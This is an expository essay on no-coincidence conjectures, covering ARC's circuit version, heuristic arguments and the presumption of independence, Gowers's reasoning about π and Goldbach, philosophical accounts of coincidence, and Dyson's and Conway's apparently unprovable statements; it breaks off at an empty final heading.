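# No-coincidence conjectures: does every surprising property of a circuit or neural network have a short explanation?

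## Circuits, certificates and heuristic arguments

A no-coincidence conjecture is the claim that whenever an object of some class, such as a circuit or a neural network, has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, there is a short explanation of the structure responsible, which an efficient program can check. An example of such a property is a trained network doing something that a network with random weights would almost never do.

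The best-known version concerns circuits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, as a precise form of an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC is a nonprofit that tries to explain what trained networks do from their internal structure, and its plan for making AI systems safe depends on such explanations existing. People don't need to be able to read the explanations, because ARC intends programs to use them for formally specified tasks such as estimating the risk of a rare failure.

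### Circuits and reversible gates

A Boolean circuit computes with bits, which are values of 0 or 1. It takes n input bits and applies a fixed list of gates in order, each producing a new bit from one or two existing ones. NOT flips its bit; AND gives 1 if both its bits are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The size of the circuit is the number of its gates. Any computer program with a fixed input length and running time can be written as a circuit. So can a neural network running on a digital computer, though the circuit is enormous.

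A circuit can be short even when the full table of its outputs is far too long to write down. A circuit with 3 input bits has only 8 possible inputs, but one with 256 input bits has 2²⁵⁶, more than any computer could ever try. Showing that such a circuit outputs 1 on every input therefore requires some kind of evidence other than checking each case.

A gate is reversible if it has as many output bits as input bits and no two inputs give the same output, so the input can always be recovered from the output. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all give 0. The Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli invented in 1980, computes AND reversibly by keeping its inputs. It turns the three bits (a, b, c) into (a, b, c XOR (a AND b)). In other words, it flips the third bit when the first two are both 1, so it swaps 110 and 111 and leaves every other input unchanged. If c starts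 as 0, the third output bit is a AND b, so reversible gates can do everything that ordinary gates can, given some spare bits.

Every gate in a reversible circuit can be undone. For example, if a circuit on three wires applies a NOT to the first wire and then a Toffoli gate across all three, the input 010 becomes 110 and then 111. Run backwards, the circuit takes 111 to 110 and then to 010. A reversible circuit on n wires therefore permutes the 2ⁿ possible strings, meaning that each string appears exactly once as an output. A circuit built from random reversible gates may behave much like a random permutation, and ARC uses this comparison to say how unlikely a given property is.

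### What a short certificate can establish

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Computer scientists use "polynomial time" as their working definition of "efficient".

A verifier is a polynomial-time program that takes an object together with a proposed certificate and either accepts or rejects. It does not have to find the certificate. Someone else may have spent years on that. Consider the formula

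(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR y) AND (x OR NOT y).

Setting x = 1 and y = 1 makes the formula true. Those two bits are the certificate, since anyone can substitute them and check the three clauses. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have short certificates of this kind. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given formula can be made true.

Adding a fourth clause, (NOT x OR NOT y), leaves no setting that makes the formula true. The question "is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to the class coNP, whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, the certificate for "no" would be a single setting that makes the formula true. A "yes" answer is harder to certify. One way is to go through all four settings and find the clause that each one breaks. Another is to notice that the first two clauses can both hold only if y is 1, and the last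 two only if y is 0. With 300 variables, the first method takes 2³⁰⁰ lines, but the second might still fit on a page if the formula contains a contradiction that someone can spot.

NP equals coNP exactly when every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of unsatisfiability, however hard to find. Most complexity theorists expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it either way. The question matters here because surprising properties of circuits, like unsatisfiability, tend to be claims that no input produces a certain behavior.

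All of this applies to every instance, including the worst case. A claim about 99% of random instances is different and often much weaker. About one in 2,300 numbers with a thousand digits is prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is right more than 99.9% of the time, but it never identifies a prime.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mixes the two standards in its conjecture. For every circuit that has the surprising property, some text must make the verifier accept, but the verifier only has to reject 99% of random circuits whatever text it is given. It may therefore accept a few circuits that lack the property, which a proof checker must never do. ARC points out that replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP.

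### The presumption of independence

A verifier that is allowed to be wrong sometimes can accept arguments weaker than proofs. Mathematicians already use such arguments, which they call heuristic, to make a claim plausible without proving it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, identify one rule behind many of them. If one has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related, one estimates the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revises that estimate if a connection is later found.

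Their first example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both hold, and so about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

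The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, which is clearly wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even and so 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes. For twin primes, parity raises the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%, and the corrected figure appears to agree with actual counts.

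Such an estimate can be wrong by chance or because everyone has overlooked a connection. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none there, or several, would not discredit it. But its probabilities don't include the risk of an overlooked connection, which is how it can assign a probability of 1 to a false statement in the case of x and x + 1.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a good heuristic argument, nothing prevents their own bias from affecting their judgments.

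### A small circuit, estimated and repaired

We can apply the rule to a circuit mechanically by giving each input bit probability 1/2 of being 1, then going through the gates in order and treating the bits entering each gate as independent. The circuit below has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and reproduces the figures of an example in Christiano and colleagues.

| Bit | Computed as | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability of 1 |
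|---|---|---|---|
| p | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| q | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| s | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| left | p AND s | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| right | q AND s | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output | left XOR right | 15/32 | 1/4 |

The estimate is exact for every gate except the last, where the procedure calculates the chance that exactly one of the two bits is 1 as (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 15/32, or about 0.47. The circuit actually outputs 1 on only two of its eight inputs, 100 and 001. The estimate is wrong because the two AND gates share the input s, so they are far from independent.

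Suppose someone points this out. When s is 0, both AND gates give 0 and so does the output. When s is 1, which happens half of the time, the AND gates pass on p and q, and the output is p XOR q. If we treat p and q as independent, they differ with probability 3/8, so the new estimate is half of that, 3/16 or about 0.19. The error has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.06. The remaining error comes from a second connection. If s is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so one of p and q is 1 and the other equals z₂. They therefore differ exactly when z₂ is 0, which happens half of the time, and the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct.

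Each repair took a sentence or two of advice and a little arithmetic. The advice saves no work in a circuit with three inputs, because one can try all eight cases. But trying every case would be impossible with three hundred inputs, while a remark about a shared wire would be just as short.

The method also gives answers where a direct check is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is a circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. Does any 256-bit input produce 256 zeros? If one treats the bits entering each operation as independent, every output bit is 1 half of the time, and a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If one also treats the outputs for the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs as independent of each other, the chance that at least one input produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

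### Proofs, samples and heuristic arguments

A simpler way to estimate how often a circuit gives 1 is to run it on random inputs and count. If a thousand runs all give 1, the true proportion is very probably close to 1. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because an overlooked connection can't make it wrong. But sampling fails for very small probabilities, because distinguishing 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs. Christiano and colleagues' main objection is that sampling doesn't explain why the circuit gives 1 as often as it does.

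The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the difference with a circuit. Eight inputs feed an upper and a lower half of seven gates each, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look haphazard, yet the output is always 1. A few dozen samples would suggest this, and checking all 256 inputs would prove it. The output is always 1 because the lower half computes the negation of the upper half. The lower half has an OR wherever the upper half has an AND, and the NOT gates are placed as this exchange requires, so the final gate always receives one 1 and one 0. Knowing this also makes it possible to tell which changes to the circuit would preserve the property, which no amount of sampling reveals.

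Checking every input is still a proof. Christiano and colleagues count it as an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces one surprising fact with a long list of cases in which the property just happens to hold. This is why they require explanations to be short.

In ARC's example the explanation amounts to a proof. Requiring a proof will often be unrealistic for large circuits, because a proof has to rule out every connection that might upset the conclusion, and the absence of structure is notoriously hard to prove. A heuristic argument presumes there are no such connections until somebody points one out, so its conclusion always stays open to revision. A proof checker outputs "proved", "disproved" or "undecided", and one valid proof settles the matter. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterpart for heuristic arguments, the heuristic estimator, which takes a claim and any number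 of arguments and always returns a best guess, even when it has no arguments.

Nobody has yet defined precisely what makes an estimator good. Christiano and colleagues list six conditions, including that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies some of these conditions for Boolean circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

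A valid argument can make even a perfect estimator's guess worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from it. Someone who selects arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed. For 99% of random circuits, ARC's conjecture requires that the verifier accept no text, even text chosen to mislead it.

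In the three-input circuit, the presumption of independence failed for a reason that can be stated in a sentence or two, but nothing so far guarantees that every failure has such a short explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, states the general belief that an independence assumption may well be false, but if it is, there is an argument that would correct the estimate if supplied as advice.

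## The digits of π and other mathematical coincidences

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers asks why mathematicians feel sure of some unproved statements and only hopeful about others. Much of his answer rests on the principle that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it, which he calls the no-coincidence principle. The reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof.

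### The case for the normality of π

A number is normal if every string of digits turns up in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Each digit then makes up a tenth of the expansion, and a three-digit string such as 137 starts at one place in every thousand. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, but nobody has come close to proving it, or has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is 0 or 1.

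Gowers cites a computation of 62.8 trillion digits of π that revealed no pattern. A bias could still appear later, but he argues that if π is not normal, there must be a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that was obvious within the first million digits.

The first step applies the no-coincidence principle. Gowers concedes he can't rigorously rule out that π contains only finitely many 7s by pure chance. He relies on his experience that such remarkable phenomena have explanations.

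He considers the second step a little weaker, because some patterns in number theory go on for a long time and then stop. His example is

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Anyone who computed e^(π√163) to twelve decimal places would see twelve 9s and guess that the number was an integer. It falls just short of an integer because it equals a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. That pattern appears early and then stops, whereas a failure of normality in π would have to involve a pattern that starts late. Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a proof that a bias creeps in after 62.8 trillion digits.

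The digits of π are fixed, so it is unclear what it means to call π "almost certainly normal". Gowers suggests that such judgments are about whether a certain kind of argument exists. Irrational numbers such as √2, e and π² are built simply from familiar numbers. Nobody knows of an argument that the digits of any such number are biased, and π seems typical of them. As a smaller example, Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to 1,000,000 and asked whether the result was prime. About 7% of the numbers in that range are prime, so he put the chance at 7%, even though only one answer was possible. The number was 1,006,441, which is prime.

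Gowers argues that the lack of a known reason counts as evidence that there isn't one because, on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find the explanation. He credits the number theorist Don Zagier with a version of this idea. Zagier argued that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that things happen exactly as one would expect, which may not need an explanation.

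### Goldbach, Riemann and P versus NP

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker has argued that such checks should add little to anyone's confidence, partly because the numbers below any fixed limit are minuscule compared with almost all the others. Gowers finds much better evidence in tables of the number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes.

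These counts closely match the predictions of a model that treats the primes as random apart from their lack of small divisors, much like the corrected estimate for twin primes. For example, the model predicts that multiples of 3 have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. If some huge even number n had no representation, then n − p could not be prime for any odd prime p below n. Gowers calls this a "conspiracy" between the primes, and nobody has seen any hint of one.

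Gowers is less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It is equivalent to the claim that the primes stray from their expected density by no more than a random model would suggest. Computers have checked it up to a height of about 3 × 10¹², and Gowers gives it at least a 90% chance of being true. His doubt comes from Andrew Odlyzko, who carried out some of the largest computations and found that the function settles into its long-run behavior very slowly. This makes it easier to imagine why a counterexample might exist far beyond the range of any computer.

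P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose answers it can efficiently check. It would be astonishing if being able to multiply numbers quickly guaranteed a quick way to factorize them, but it is hard to assign this a probability. Gowers therefore widens his principle to a "no-miracle principle", which covers apparent miracles that can't be naturally described in terms of probability.

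Gowers also discusses formulas made of clauses with three variables each. A known algorithm can satisfy about 7/8 of the clauses, and Johan Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP. If P equaled NP, it would be quite a coincidence that people find it easy to satisfy 87.5% of the clauses and extremely hard to satisfy 87.6%. Gowers thinks P and NP almost certainly differ, though he is slightly less confident of this than of Goldbach's conjecture, because researchers have found very surprising algorithms before.

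### Chebyshev's bias

In these examples, mathematicians see no reason for a coincidence and infer that there isn't one. Chebyshev's bias, by contrast, is a surprising pattern that does occur. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, which puts it in the class written 1 mod 4 or 3 mod 4. The ratio of the sizes of the two classes tends to 1 as more primes are counted, but in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the 3 mod 4 class seems to stay ahead.

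| Primes up to | 1 mod 4 | 3 mod 4 | Lead of 3 mod 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 87 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 609 | 619 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 4,783 | 4,808 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,175 | 39,322 | 147 |

The 1 mod 4 primes first take the lead at 26,861, and they lose it again at the next prime.

The heuristic reason involves the squares of primes. Number theorists compare the two classes using formulas that count each prime as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, each cube as 1/3, and so on. Neither class has a built-in advantage in this combined count. But the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the squares of odd primes all fall into the class 1 mod 4, and that class tends to contain fewer primes to compensate.

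The expected shortfall is half the number of odd primes up to √x. For x = 1,000,000, there are 167 odd primes below 1,000, so the 3 mod 4 primes should lead by about 84. They actually lead by 147, which is compatible with the argument because the count also fluctuates by similar amounts.

Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak turned this reasoning into a conditional theorem in 1994. They assumed a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis and that the heights of the relevant zeros have no simple arithmetic relations. Under these assumptions, the 3 mod 4 primes are ahead for about 99.59% of all x, on a logarithmic scale that gives the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 the same weight as the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000. On that scale, two classes chosen by fair coin tosses would each lead about half the time.

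Nobody has proved the result without such assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses Chebyshev's bias as its example of a real pattern that looks like an outrageous coincidence. Mathematicians understand the reason for the pattern but can't fully prove it, so ARC doesn't define a reason as a proof.

### Telling outrageous coincidences from ordinary ones

Unlikely things happen often in mathematics because so many things could happen. In the discussion below its post, the Alignment Research Center proposes a way to allow for this. Ten bits can specify any one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 statements. If each statement had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true, and none of those would need a reason.

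There are 2ⁿ statements that take n bits to specify. If each has probability p, about 2ⁿ × p of them should hold by chance. A coincidence is outrageous only if p is far smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, so that even one case would be unexpected.

Gowers's rough definition of a miracle is similar, although ARC isn't certain that he means quite the same thing. He counts an event as a miracle if it was very unlikely beforehand and has a very simple description. The six digits of π from the 20th decimal place onwards are 626433, which surprises nobody, although that sequence was just as unlikely beforehand as 000000. Somewhere before the 800th digit there are six 9s in a row, which Gowers calls surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation. The chance of a run of six identical digits in that stretch is a little under 1%, because there are nearly 800 places where it could start and ten digits it could consist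 of. π is also only one of several constants whose digits people like to look at.

In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger points out that in e = 2.718281828…, digits 3 to 6 are the same as digits 7 to 10. He thinks this is true "Just Because!" The chance of that particular repetition is one in 10,000. But if we allow ten starting places, ten kinds of pattern and ten well-known constants, we have 1,000 statements, and the chance that at least one of them holds is about one in ten. Zeilberger's answer therefore seems right, since finding such a pattern takes only mild luck.

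A more famous example is e^π − π, which equals 19.9991 to four decimal places. A number with a random fractional part has a probability of about one in 550 of being this close to an integer, within about 0.0009. But many other formulas are equally simple. We get 400 by joining three symbols, each either e or π, with two operations chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, counting both ways of placing the brackets and without removing duplicates. So it isn't very surprising that one of them comes this close to an integer.

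The count shows that e^π − π doesn't need a reason to be so close to 20, but it doesn't rule one out, and there is a partial reason. By a known identity, the terms (8πk² − 2)e^(−πk²) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to exactly 1. The first term accounts for nearly all of the total, so e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, this is close to 20. Replacing e^π with 8π − 2 lowers the value by about 0.008, and replacing 7π with 22 raises it by about 0.009. The near-cancellation of these errors seems to have no explanation and doesn't need one.

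The same calculation gives a very different result for e^(π√163). The number is within 10⁻¹² of an integer, and the chance of landing as close as it does is about one in 670 billion. Even among a million formulas of similar length, the chance of finding such a near miss would be less than two in a million. By this standard there must be a reason, which is the series described earlier. The series also explains other near misses. For example, e^(π√67) is 147197952743.9999987 to seven places, just short of 5,280³ + 744.

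Someone's estimate of these chances depends on what they already know. Gowers points out that φ¹⁰⁰/√5, where φ is the golden ratio (1 + √5)/2, is extremely close to an integer. This will amaze a person who sees only a random combination of roots, but anyone who knows the formula for the Fibonacci numbers will expect it, because the integer is the 100th Fibonacci number. Similarly, 163 is the largest n for which the number system built from √−n has unique factorization into primes, and a mathematician who knew this would be less surprised to hear that e^(π√163) is special.

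The counting rule also depends on the choice of language, because a statement that takes ten bits in one language may take fifty in another. Gowers admits he has no watertight definition of a simple description, but he suggests that a statement is more natural the less it relies on arbitrary constants. "If every element of a group is its own inverse, then the order of multiplication doesn't matter" is more natural than the corresponding false statement about elements whose fifth power is the identity, because the number 5 has no special role in the definition of a group.

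### What philosophers mean by a coincidence

Philosophers who write about mathematical coincidences mostly ask whether the facts share an explanation, rather than how probable they are. Lange (2010) argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that the parts of a coincidence have no common explanation, even if they follow from the same underlying facts, and that a result isn't a coincidence merely because it is surprising or unforeseen.

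One of his examples is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. If n is even, pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on gives n/2 pairs that each add up to n + 1, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2. If n is odd, the same pairing gives (n − 1)/2 pairs and leaves the middle number, (n + 1)/2. The total again simplifies to n(n + 1)/2. From these two calculations alone, the agreement between the formulas looks like luck. But writing the sum forwards and then backwards underneath gives n columns that each add up to n + 1, whether n is even or odd, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). This second proof explains both cases together, so their agreement is not a coincidence.

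Another example comes from the keypad of a calculator. Typing three digits along any row, column or main diagonal, then the same digits in reverse, always gives a number divisible by 37, such as 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen such numbers, and if each had an independent one in 37 chance of being divisible by 37, the probability that all of them were would be about 10⁻²⁵. The explanation is that the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so the number equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Dividing each of the sixteen numbers by 37 would also prove the fact, but it would still seem like a coincidence.

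By contrast, the thirteenth digits of π and e, counting the digit before the decimal point, are both 9. Nobody has found an explanation that covers both, and there is no reason to expect one. This is the first place where the two expansions agree, and two sequences of random digits would take ten places on average to do so.

In *Explaining coincidences*, De Rizzo (2021) extends the idea to physical events. He holds that facts are not coincidental if a single general law or pattern applies to them jointly and explains why they all hold. Suppose a child throws a toy plane, which breaks in two, and each half hits the same note on a different piano. The throw caused both events, but the matching notes are a coincidence because the laws of motion apply to each half separately and don't explain the match. By contrast, if a bullet is fired horizontally and a cartridge is dropped at the same moment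 from the same height, it is not a coincidence that they land at the same time (ignoring air resistance), because gravity explains why they do.

De Rizzo requires that the pattern be neither too general nor too specific. For example, "a list of facts holds because each fact on it holds" is too general because it applies to any list. He doubts that anyone can fully define when a pattern unifies facts in the right way. A computer program that checks explanations can't rely on judgments about unification, which is one reason ARC's conjecture leaves unification undefined and instead limits the explanation's length and the time for checking it.

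In this literature, a coincidence need not be surprising. De Rizzo's example is that he washes his hands while the Queen of England walks her dogs. Gowers uses the word for something that looks improbable before anyone knows whether it has an explanation. Restated in these terms, his principle is that nothing outrageously improbable in mathematics is a coincidence in Lange's sense. This could be false. *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation* (Baker, 2009) opens with a remark by the philosopher Michael Potter, who grants that accidental mathematical truths are repugnant to anyone who believes in a fundamentally ordered universe, but denies that this rules them out.

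### Do striking facts call for explanation?

Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, attacks the assumption that some facts are striking, and that we have reason to reject any theory on which a striking fact has no explanation. This assumption sounds much like Gowers's principle. According to Baras, two philosophical arguments rely on it. Some philosophers argue that there must be a God or many universes because it is too striking to be an accident that our universe allows life. Hartry Field argues against mathematical facts that exist independently of our minds, on the grounds that it would be too striking if mathematicians' beliefs just happened to match them.

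Baras accepts that we should look for an explanation in everyday cases. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails for a hundred tosses, we should stop believing that it is an ordinary coin. But he thinks that ordinary probability theory is enough to tell us this. Let C be the hypothesis that the tosses are fair and independent, and E the alternating sequence. After seeing E, we should consider C less likely than not if

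P(E | not C) / P(E | C) > P(C) / P(not C).

Suppose we were a million times more confident in C than in its negation, and a rigged coin would produce this sequence only one time in a million. The probability of E under C is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the left side is about 10²⁴ and the right side is 10⁶. We should therefore give up C, and we don't need a special rule about striking facts to reach this conclusion.

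This reasoning draws on our experience, because we know that people and natural processes often produce simple patterns. If we roll a die repeatedly and get 621626526626412, we could explain the result by supposing that an invisible being likes that exact sequence, but we have no reason to take this hypothesis seriously. Baras thinks arguments about the universe have a problem here, because nobody has experience of how universes form. He also complains that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what makes a fact striking.

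Gowers can accept most of this. He describes how mathematicians update their beliefs in roughly the same probabilistic terms, and he presents mathematical experience as support for his principle. He also has at least a rough account of strikingness, as low probability combined with a simple description. Baras could reply that we should then just talk about probabilities and drop the notion of strikingness. Doing so would make little difference to this topic.

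It is harder to say whether probabilities make sense for facts that couldn't have been otherwise. The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks that agreement between necessary facts can still call for explanation, as a message spelled out in the digits of π would. Gowers addresses the problem by treating each fact as one member of a class of similar facts. ARC's task is easier in this respect because one can choose a circuit at random and ask how likely it is to have a given property.

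However, Baras's emphasis on experience makes the principle harder to extend to circuits. Mathematicians have experience with theorems about primes and groups, but hardly any with arbitrary large circuits. And even if a particular surprising circuit very probably has an explanation, it doesn't follow that every such circuit has one, as ARC's conjecture requires.

### How the principle differs from induction

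One reader of the Alignment Research Center's post asked whether the principle was just the problem of induction, or why we should expect past patterns to continue. The reply uses a hypothetical in which 11% of the first million digits of π are 3s. In a million random digits, the number of 3s would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300, so an excess of 10,000 would be enormous.

Induction would lead us to expect about 11% of later digits to be 3s as well. If the no-coincidence principle is true, there should be a reason for the excess, but that reason might not imply that the excess continues. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct and the principle would be false.

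An explanation can also show that a pattern will end. The reason for the twelve 9s after the decimal point of e^(π√163) also explains why they stop, whereas induction from the 9s alone would suggest that they go on forever. Gowers gives a simpler example, in which straight lines join every pair of points on a circle and divide the inside into regions, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside the circle. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. Someone who had thought about how the regions arise could have predicted that the doubling would end, because n points never give more than n⁴ regions, and repeated doubling eventually exceeds n⁴.

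Gowers also constructs a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The rival states that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but all other even numbers greater than 2 are. Every even number that anyone has checked fits both conjectures, so extending the observed pattern gives no reason to prefer one. Gowers prefers Goldbach's because it could be false only if the primes were distributed in some unexpected way, while the rival is false if they are distributed as expected.

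ARC replies that the principle and induction can support each other. If a surprising pattern has a reason, that reason may justify expecting the pattern to continue. And mathematicians have usually found reasons for apparently outrageous coincidences, which is inductive evidence that such reasons always exist. Gowers offers no deeper justification, and finds it rather mysterious that mathematics contains so many patterns and that they so often have explanations.

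## Mathematical truths that may hold for no reason

Several mathematicians have argued that some mathematical facts have no explanation. Even if they are right, the no-coincidence principle could still hold, provided that none of those facts is an outrageous coincidence.

### Reversed powers of 2

In 2005, the website Edge asked more than a hundred people what they believed but could not prove. The physicist and mathematician Freeman Dyson answered that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. For example, 131072 is a power of 2, but its reverse, 270131, is not a power of 5. Dyson wanted a statement that was true, unprovable and simple enough for anyone to understand.

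He believed it because of a short calculation. Each power of 2 is on average about 0.301 digits longer than the one before, so there are about 1/0.301 = 3.32 powers of 2 of any given length. There are about 1.43 powers of 5 of each length, which makes 4.75 pairs. There are 9 × 10^(d−1) numbers with d digits. If the reverse of a power of 2 is equally likely to be any of them, the expected number of matches with d digits is

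4.75 / (9 × 10^(d−1)).

The expected number of matches is 0.53 for one-digit numbers and 0.053 for two-digit numbers, and the total over all lengths is 0.59. A match among the small numbers would therefore not have been surprising, but one can easily check that there are none below a billion. For numbers with ten or more digits, the total is 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, consistent with Dyson's figure of less than one in a billion.

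The digits aren't random. Every power of 5 ends in 5, and the last five digits of a large one can form only eight patterns (*A Challenge From Dyson*, 2014). This hardly changes the estimate, because for each pattern, the chance that a large power of 2 begins with those five digits in reverse is still roughly one in 100,000. *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (2014) gives the example of 2¹⁹, which is 524288. Its reverse, 882425, ends in 25, as every power of 5 above 5 does, but dividing it by 25 gives 35297, which doesn't end in 5, so 882425 isn't a power of 5.

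Dyson thought the randomness also made his statement unprovable, because a proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits. By contrast, he noted that it is easy to prove that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 3, because reversing a number's digits doesn't change whether it is divisible by 3, and no power of 2 is divisible by 3.

### Conway's games

John Conway found similar examples in games like the Collatz problem. In that problem, you take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 7, you eventually reach 1. The same seems to happen from every other starting number, but nobody has proved it.

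Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, describes a game in which a player repeatedly multiplies a number by the first of 24 listed fractions that gives a whole number. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a starting number from which the game never reaches 1, although the system can't prove this. Conway constructs this number by encoding a search for a contradiction in the axioms, so that the game reaches 1 only if the search succeeds. The reason the game never reaches 1 is that the axioms are consistent, and by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

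Conway's simpler example may have no such reason. His rule replaces 2k with 3k, 4k + 1 with 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 with 3k − 1. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Even numbers grow by half and odd numbers shrink by about a quarter, so if both are equally common, the numbers should roughly double every twelve steps. Conway followed the sequence past 10⁴⁰⁰ and considers it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that it never returns to 8.

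If 3n/2 and 3n/4 are equally likely to follow n, each step multiplies 1/n by either 2/3 or 4/3. These average to 1, so the expected value of 1/n stays the same. The chance that the sequence ever falls by a factor of F is therefore at most 1/F, so once it has passed 10⁴⁰⁰, its chance of returning to 8 is less than one in 10³⁹⁹.

The sequence from 82 falls by a factor of about 76,000 over 227 steps in which it should have grown by a factor of almost 2¹⁹. Conway admits that this "casts some doubt" on his probabilistic arguments. But by the same bound, up to one number in 76,000 should begin a fall this large, and his graph covers about 240,000 numbers (six sequences, each followed for 20,000 steps in each direction). Neighboring numbers share the same fall, which reduces the chance of seeing at least one to something like 10 or 20%, so the fall is only slightly surprising.

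Conway believes that nobody can prove that the sequence from 8 never returns, because there is always a tiny chance that it will. He adds that nobody can prove that this claim is unprovable either. If the sequence did return, following it for long enough would refute the claim. Proving that the claim cannot be refuted would therefore prove that the sequence never returns.

### Does the lack of a reason make a statement unprovable?

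Neither Dyson nor Conway proves that his example is unprovable. In *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable*, Calude (2018) treats it as an open question whether Dyson's statement is true and whether the standard axioms of set theory can prove it.

A statement that seems almost certain on statistical grounds may still have a proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. For a given z there are about z² choices of x and y, and each has a chance of roughly 1/zⁿ of working. When n is 4 or more, the sum of these chances over all z is finite, and the part of it beyond any large z is tiny. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2*, points out that the theorem therefore seemed almost certain to be true, much like Dyson's statement.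 Andrew Wiles eventually proved it through a connection with elliptic curves and modular forms, without using the statistical argument.

Aaronson still thinks most statements of this kind seem hopeless to prove for the same reason they seem true. His son's example is that 1024 appears to be the last power of 2 that one can double without carrying a digit. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 4 or less, the chance of another example beyond 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁹⁰.

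Even if all these statements are unprovable, they don't contradict Gowers's principle, because heuristic arguments predict that Dyson's statement is true, that Conway's sequence never returns and that 1024 is the last of its kind. A counterexample would be the outrageous coincidence. If somebody found a 40-digit power of 2 whose reverse was a power of 5, the principle would imply that there must be a reason.

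### The bits of Ω

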